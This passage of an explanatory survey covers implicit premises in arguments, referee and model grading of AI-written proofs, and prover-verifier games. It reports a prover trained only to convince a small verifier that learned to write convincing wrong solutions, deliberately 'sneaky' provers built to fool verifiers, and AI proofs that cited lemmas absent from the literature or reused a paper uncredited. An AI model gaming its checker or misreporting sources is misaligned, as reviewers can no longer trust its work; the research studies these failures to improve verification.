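The datasets' own premises hardly helped, perhaps because their wording was too different from the claim's. The model's chains had an advantage, since the prompt asked for reasoning that ended with the claim. A program that confirmed everything would score 100% on this test, but longer chains also improved the results when Feng and Hunter mixed in unhelpful premises. They note that their experiments classify fixed candidates and don't test free generation of premises.

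In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter told the model whether a premise supported or opposed a claim and asked for statements connecting the two. One argument was that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odour. When asked for a single statement, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for six, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health, and so on. A reader who accepts the single statement could easily doubt the longer version.

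The pipeline then classified each pair as supporting, opposing or unrelated. It was right 42.6% of the time without added premises and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because the model already had the supporting and opposing labels when it wrote the premises, these figures measure how well the pipeline recovers a known relation. They aren't evidence that the writer had those premises in mind.

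### Why many premises fill the same gap

The deduction theorem shows exactly which premises can complete an argument. Let P be the stated premises, C the conclusion and X whatever we add:

P, X ⊢ C  if and only if  X ⊢ P → C

So X fills the gap exactly when it entails "if P, then C". Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, calls this statement the argument's *associated conditional*. Adding it makes any argument valid, even "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia". Any stronger statement works too. For example, each of these would complete Charlie's second step:

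- If Charlie was born in 2005, he is at most 18 in 2023.
- Someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.
- Nobody who lives with a parent is over 18.
- Charlie is at most 10 in 2023.

All four are consistent with step 1, so the solver gives no basis for choosing among them. Choosing the most probable one doesn't help either. Every candidate entails the associated conditional, so none can be more probable than that conditional. A search for the most probable premise therefore leads to the conditional itself, which only restates the step.

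People also disagree about what an argument leaves out. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), five trained annotators looked for unstated premises and conclusions in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Their agreement on whether a tweet had one was 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement depended heavily on who was annotating, with one group of three reaching 0.759 on a batch of tweets and another reaching 0.324 under the same guidelines. For an angry tweet about false data and children's vaccines, one annotator reconstructed an argument about the false data, a second reconstructed one about political control, and a third found nothing missing. If trained readers disagree about what is missing, a model's list of unstated premises can't simply be graded against one correct answer.

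### Tests of a premise list

A list of premises is *minimal* if the conclusion no longer follows when any one of them is removed. A solver can check this by deleting the premises one at a time, which would expose unnecessary ones like some of VeriCoT's. But an argument can have several minimal lists. *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding in Weighted Structured Argumentation* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) gives the example of someone who concludes that Bob is happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and has people around him who seem to love him. The missing premise could be that researchers are generally happy, or that giving and receiving love makes people happy. Both reconstructions receive the highest score for minimality and consistency.

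The paper proposes five further criteria, such as how much of the original argument a reconstruction keeps, but they don't rule out the trivial answer. That answer, "If Bob is wealthy, a researcher, makes people happy and is loved, then he is happy", uses all four stated facts and adds only one premise, so the paper's similarity formulas rank it above both sensible reconstructions. For the level of detail, the paper offers one rule that favours short reconstructions and another that favours long ones, and leaves the choice to the user.

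Hitchcock proposes stating the missing premise as a generalization. In "Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair," that premise is that anyone with red hair is trustworthy, which a critic can check against other people. Pastor and Oostdijk required the reconstructed argument to fit a recognized pattern, such as an appeal to someone in a position to know.

However, generalizing an unstated premise can commit the author to too much. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Trudy Govier discusses Garrett Hardin's argument that since it wouldn't be shocking to sterilize a woman after her twentieth child, the limit could be lowered until it achieved population control. The associated conditional only repeats this inference. A more general premise would be that anything permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. That premise is much easier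 to refute, but Hardin may never have believed it.

Govier also rejects the idea that an argument must be missing a premise whenever its stated premises don't guarantee its conclusion. A forecast of rain can be a good reason to take an umbrella even if it doesn't guarantee that you should. Adding the rule "if the forecast is for rain, take an umbrella" makes the argument valid, but the rule is false for someone staying indoors. A formal proof needs some such rule, so whoever adds it should label it as their own addition, not the author's.

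Attributing premises to a source works best when the source is a document, because a person can compare each premise with the quoted passage. Attribution doesn't show that the list of premises is complete. If the benefits document had an exception on a later page, VeriCoT could quote the main rule accurately and still reach the wrong answer. Commonsense premises have no passage to compare them with, and the "commonsense" label itself needs checking, as the premise about tax law shows.

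Another test is to give the premises and conclusion to a checker that has not seen the prompt, the document or the argument. If the checker can't derive the conclusion, a premise may be missing. A solver is a strict checker because it has no facts about ages or parents beyond those in the formulas. A second language model is more lenient because it may supply the same unstated fact as the first. Replacing words such as "age" with invented ones, as Li did with the names in arithmetic, should make it harder for the model to supply that fact. It may also help to ask the checker for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, if the premises give Charlie's birth year and the upper limit on his age, and the conclusion is that he is at most 15, the checker need only answer that he could be 18. None of these studies measured how often language models pass such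 a test.

### Whether the model used those premises

A list of premises can pass every test without describing how the model reached its answer. VeriCoT looks for premises after the argument is finished, by prompting a model for statements that would support each step. The model that wrote the argument might have subtracted 2005 from 2023, or it might have relied on the assumption that anyone described as a child qualifies and then produced a plausible explanation. Both processes could produce the same four sentences and therefore the same list.

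Hitchcock makes a similar observation about people. Hitchcock concluded that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and wasn't conscious of having omitted any premise. In such cases there may be no unstated premise to recover, only a habit of drawing that kind of conclusion.

Because the conclusion follows from the listed premises, someone who only wants to know whether Charlie qualifies doesn't need to know how the model reached it. But an office that plans to let the model decide a thousand applications does, because a list of premises for one case can't show which rule the model will apply to the next. The office would learn more by changing Charlie's birth year to 1995 and asking again, since a model that uses the age limit should now answer that he doesn't qualify.

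### Context hidden in a predicate

Even a complete list of premises can rely on unstated context in the meanings of its words. A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation, such as `LivesWith`. VeriCoT translates step 4 as `Qualifies(charlie)`, which omits the year 2023 and doesn't identify the benefit. `LivesWith(charlie, bob)` has no date either. If Charlie spends term time at a university, whether he lives with Bob depends on how the benefits office defines living with someone. The derivation is valid under any definition of the predicates, but what it proves about Charlie depends on which definition is used. VeriCoT's files explain each symbol in an English comment, such as "whether person lives with another person", but the solver ignores comments.

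Anyone who writes the formulas can hide a missing premise in a definition. Suppose the benefit is only for families with savings below some limit. A list that states every premise openly would include the premise that Bob's savings are below that limit. But if `Parent` is defined as "parent with savings below the limit", the list doesn't need that premise, because it is already part of the statement that Bob is Charlie's `Parent`. FormalFlow's theorem that assumed its own conclusion also had an assumption hidden behind a name.

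Treating two phrases as equivalent also adds a premise. Feng and Hunter's software gives "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" a similarity score of 0.85, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so it uses the same symbol for both. This allows the valid inference from walking to moving, but also the invalid one from moving to walking. The match isn't on the list of premises, but Feng and Hunter point out that the software displays it, so a reader can object. VeriCoT makes a similar match when it uses `LivesWith` for both the document's rule and Charlie's situation.

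A premise list therefore needs a glossary that defines each predicate, including the relevant dates and how to treat borderline cases. A reader can substitute the definitions into the conclusion and see whether the result still answers the original question. The definitions are in ordinary words, so this works only if the writer and reader already understand those words the same way.

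## Training and testing judges of prose proofs

When a proof's premises and definitions are in ordinary words, a judge, such as a mathematician or another language model, has to decide whether the argument works. Such judges can follow arguments that are hard to write in Lean, but they can also supply a missing premise without noticing.

### Mathematicians as referees

The most careful record of experts judging AI proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee prose solutions. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used with a single prompt. The other three were academic teams' *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times. Each system had 24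 hours and no human help. One system's solution to one problem was missing because of a technical fault, so there were 39 submissions.

Thirty experts reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution had two or three referees, who could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions were minor if a specialist could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, so a passing proof could still contain a gap.

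Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. According to the referees, the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, suggests that this happens because routine steps appear over and over in training data and new ones don't. Several rejected submissions had trouble with premises:

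- One relied on a published theorem that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The theorem assumes that bending the paper into a band preserves distances. The maps in the problem stretch some lengths and shrink others, so the theorem didn't apply.
- One rested on two lemmas that it attributed to the literature. Neither seems to appear in the papers it cited, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them.
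- One set out to prove the opposite of the true answer. It also added a hypothesis it didn't need, and spent most of its length verifying that hypothesis.

Three systems solved the Möbius band problem by adapting an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. Two of them did not cite the paper, although they reused even its labels.

Referees could also judge answers to a question that had not been fully solved. It concerned a weighted sum of independent variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The problem was to find every p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. This condition fails for any p between 1/2 and 1, because with two equal weights the sum reaches p only if both variables are 1, which has probability p². The contributors could prove that it holds for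 p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and it may hold up to 1/3. One submission passed with a different partial answer, which covered p = 1/k for every whole number k and p = 2/k for k of at least 6. A grader who could only compare it with the contributors' answer might well have marked it wrong.

Judging prose proofs takes a lot of work. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that models add to the work by citing published results as if they were stronger than they are and by making crucial mistakes deep in tedious calculations.

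First Proof (2026) changed its scoring for a third batch, reported in October, so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank submission or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. A system could therefore score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof.

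ProofCouncil, a harness that calls GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine of the ten new problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every submission from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors. Citations had improved, but referees still found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

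### How many errors model graders miss

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the second batch's referee reports into a test for model graders. They kept 16 submissions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 distinct errors in total. A grader got credit for an error only if it identified the passage and gave the right reason. One error was a step that asserted, without calculation, that a certain operation reverses the relation between two objects.

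When GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole, it caught only 54% of the errors the referees had found, although its prompt told it to check definitions and citations and to look for counterexamples. About three-quarters of the errors it reported matched one of the referees'. These figures cover false statements, bad definitions and unjustified steps together, so they don't give a separate rate for missing premises.

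In the researchers' own method, a model first rewrites the proof as a set of *modules*, each with explicit premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. A module can inherit premises from its section, so a remark such as "in this section, let S be a vector space" still applies where it should. Modules can't depend on each other in a circle. A model then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of the modules it relies on as given. It also has to check that the argument establishes those modules' premises before using their conclusions. The submission that misused the Möbius band theorem failed because it used the theorem without establishing its premises.

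In one olympiad solution, an early lemma showed that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as if it proved that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma. The mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but the module for the later step put the lemma's exact statement next to the argument that misused it, and the grader caught the mistake.

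On the First Proof submissions, the modules raised the share of errors found from 54% to 66%, with about the same proportion of false alarms. Repeating the check raised the share to 71%, while repetition hardly helped the plain grader. There were 24 errors, so the first improvement amounts to about three. The test also leaves out submissions on which the referees disagreed, which are probably the hardest to grade. GPT-5.5 itself compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which predictions matched it.

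A larger test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later acknowledged a total of 109 errors. The grader, GPT-5.4 mini, only had to locate each error. After eight runs, it missed roughly 40% of them with either method, though modules gave somewhat better results. The same model found around 90% of the faulty steps in competition proofs, so success on these short proofs is a poor guide to how well a grader will do on research papers. Newer models may do better on such papers.

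For the First Proof submissions, Barkallah and colleagues added a step that compares the proved theorem with the original problem. The grading model is given the problem and the module that states the theorem, but not the rest of the proof. In the booklet example, this check might flag the theorem's unexplained use of four times a number of sheets. But the prompt also states that the booklet is folded from whole sheets, so the grader might accept the theorem for the same reason that the prover wrote it.

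Whether a proof has a gap also depends on the reader. *QEDBENCH* uses two sets of model-written grading instructions, one for an undergraduate course and its textbook definitions, the other for a reader with an expert's common knowledge. A proof that leaves out a standard lemma might pass under one set and lose marks under the other. The graders could both be right, because the two sets allow different unstated premises.

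*OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four models review each solution to an open problem, with strict instructions to check its assumptions and not to fill in a missing lemma. The models can also give partial credit, including for a reduction that removes part of the difficulty. Lean benchmarks that accept only a finished proof can't reward such a conditional result. The instructions suit conditional claims well, but they can't prevent a model from filling in a missing fact without noticing.

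A panel's verdict can also be misleading if software records a failed model call as a rejection. This happened in a run described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), where software sent a prover's claimed solution to three verifier models. Gemini and GPT found serious flaws. The call to Claude failed before Claude read the proof, but the software recorded a rejection, so the stored votes look unanimous. This proof deserved rejection, but the failed call would have counted against a correct proof too.

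### Using a learned verifier as the reward

Developers can train a prover on a judge's verdicts. When the judge is Lean, an invalid proof gets no reward unless the prover exploits a bug. For prose proofs, developers usually have to train the judge as well.

For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had experts score model-written proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall but had minor errors or missing details, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score. The verifier could predict the right score and still invent problems, so another model checked whether the listed problems were real. DeepSeek then rewarded the prover for writing proofs that the verifier scored highly and for assessing its own proofs accurately, so that the prover earned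 more reward by admitting a flaw than by hiding it.

A verifier trained like this learns from the experts' scores how complete a proof must be. If the experts routinely accept proofs that leave a certain kind of premise unstated, the verifier will probably learn to accept them too.

A system can also use a verifier to select proofs after training. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes tests in which one of Nvidia's Nemotron models both writes and checks olympiad proofs. The system starts with 128 attempts at a problem and checks each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks remain and all of them give a score of 1. Otherwise it revises the best proofs and tries again, for up to eight rounds. If no proof has passed by then, it submits the highest-ranked one.

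Repeating a check helps if the checks are independent. If each check has a 5% chance of detecting a certain flaw, 64 checks have a 96% chance. But if the model never detects that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one. When a single objection is enough to reject a proof, more checks also mean more correct proofs are rejected. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, 64 checks reject about 47% of correct proofs.

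A prover can learn to exploit a verifier's blind spots during training, because proofs that do so earn rewards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing a small learned verifier, the prover's answers at first improved, then got worse. The researchers stopped each round of training when fewer than 20% of the answers were correct. By then the prover had mostly learned to write convincing but incorrect solutions.

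### Prover-verifier games

One remedy is to train the verifier on solutions designed to fool it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) worked out the theory in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They borrowed the idea from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier.

In their game, the verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. The players' incentives therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

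In one experiment, the task was to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that location. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch it could find, and the verifier checked the patch and answered "no".

A good outcome has two properties. *Completeness* means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the true answer is "yes". *Soundness* means that no prover can convince it when the true answer is "no". Whether the game leads to these properties depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies:

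| Order of play | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses after seeing the question | It can settle on the right answer to that question and ignore the prover |
| The prover chooses, then the verifier, and then the question appears | The prover does best by revealing nothing |
| Both choose at once, and then the question appears | The verifier may ignore the prover, and neither gains by changing alone |
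| The verifier chooses first, before the question appears | Nothing, in theory |

A prover can sometimes lower its average penalty by revealing nothing. Suppose half the questions have the answer "yes", and the prover's penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the messages are useless, the verifier always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages instead let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average penalty rises to 1.20, because the prover loses more on the "no" questions than it gains on the others.

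When the verifier chooses its strategy first, it has to allow for the prover's best response. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which the prover is making its best response and the verifier couldn't do better with any other strategy. Anil and colleagues proved that these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound pairs. If a prover could fool the verifier, or couldn't convince it of a true "yes", the verifier would do better with a strategy without that weakness.

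The proof assumes the verifier has such a strategy available. It also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, which isn't guaranteed with neural networks. The players' rewards depend only on questions that can come up in the game, so an equilibrium doesn't determine how the verifier will behave on other questions.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school word problems with known answers. They used one language model as the prover, and the prompt assigned it either a helpful role, writing a correct and convincing solution, or a sneaky role, writing a convincing solution with a wrong answer. In the main experiment, the verifier was another language model, trained with a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover.

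Training went in rounds. The researchers first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier. For each problem and role, the prover wrote several solutions, which earned these rewards:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, score above average by v | v | −v |
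| Wrong answer, score above average by v | −v | v |
| Any answer, score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as right ones. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted every attack after the initial round, within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks on a smaller verifier kept working until the fourth round. These tests cover only a few methods of attack, so they don't establish soundness.

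The size of the verifier mattered. Training was unstable with a verifier a tenth as large as the smaller one. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings may be part of the reason, but the prover may also be able to easily predict the weaknesses of a verifier much like itself.

### The effect on human checkers

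The researchers tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they trained another prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly.

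The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which got far fewer answers right. But they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training a prover only to convince the verifier, with no reward for correct answers, did not significantly change the contractors' accuracy.

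The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

They also proved a theorem like that of Anil and colleagues, again for a verifier that chooses first. At equilibrium, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. But "correct" here means only that the final answer matches the known one. A verifier could satisfy the theorem by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps. In practice the verifier is too small to do this reliably, so it presumably learns to look for signs of good reasoning. Even so, neither player loses reward when a solution reaches the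 right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, or from a premise the problem never stated.

One of the sneaky prover's published solutions mistranslates the problem into equations. In a simpler case, a problem might say that Tom has three more apples than Ann, and a solution might begin with T = 3A. If every later line follows from the one before, a judge who checks only those steps will accept the solution, so the verifier also has to compare the equation with the problem. Training encouraged this comparison because such a mistake usually leads to a wrong answer.

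Training with the game requires problems with known answers, and the researchers used only one set of fairly easy, standardized problems. They didn't test whether the verifier's skill or the prover's clear style carried over to other subjects. It isn't obvious how to use the game on the research problems in First Proof, where the required answer is more often a proof than a number.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

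Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to make its solution readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution to convince a small verifier. As before, the translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. The prompt for that role includes the right answer so that the translator can avoid it.

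Kim and Lee proved that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer and no solution with a wrong one. They then compared the systems on 1,024 school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

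The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the new system lost almost no accuracy. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better organized over two rounds. The models were also small and old. The ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof.

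The solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to keep those answers too. In the theoretical game, the translator would then try to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, as its sneaky counterpart does. In the experiment, Kim and Lee avoided encouraging this by giving convincing translations of wrong answers a negative reward.

A translation is called *faithful* here if its final answer matches the solver's. This condition is much weaker than fidelity between a formal statement and a claim. If the solver reached its answer by assuming that a train travels at 60 km/h, the translation could leave out that assumption or replace it with another and still count as faithful. The translation is a new argument for the same answer, and a reader can't use it to find out what the solver assumed.

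### Proving answers to a fixed verifier

Another approach is to write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. Kirchner and colleagues cite an example from 2024, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues.

For example, suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest number that divides both, and gives the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the subtraction is right. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. For other pairs a and b, the proof is a pair of integers u and v for which ua + vb equals the claimed divisor. A model can learn to write such proofs by imitating ones that the verifier accepts, or by receiving a reward each time the verifier accepts its proof.

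This verifier is sound for every pair of numbers and against every prover, because its soundness doesn't depend on any training. Completeness depends on how the prover was trained, so a model trained on four-digit numbers may fail on ten-digit ones. The verifier will then reject its proof, and the user will know that something went wrong. With a learned verifier, an unfamiliar question can lead the prover to write a faulty proof and the verifier to accept it.

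The verifier for common divisors can't miss a premise, since the two numbers define the question completely. For the question about the booklet, whoever writes the verifier has to decide whether the folding is a premise and, if so, include it. A learned judge that reads the customer's prompt could find the premise there and flag any proof that used it without stating it. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee didn't train their verifiers to do this; they trained them only to predict whether the final answer was right.
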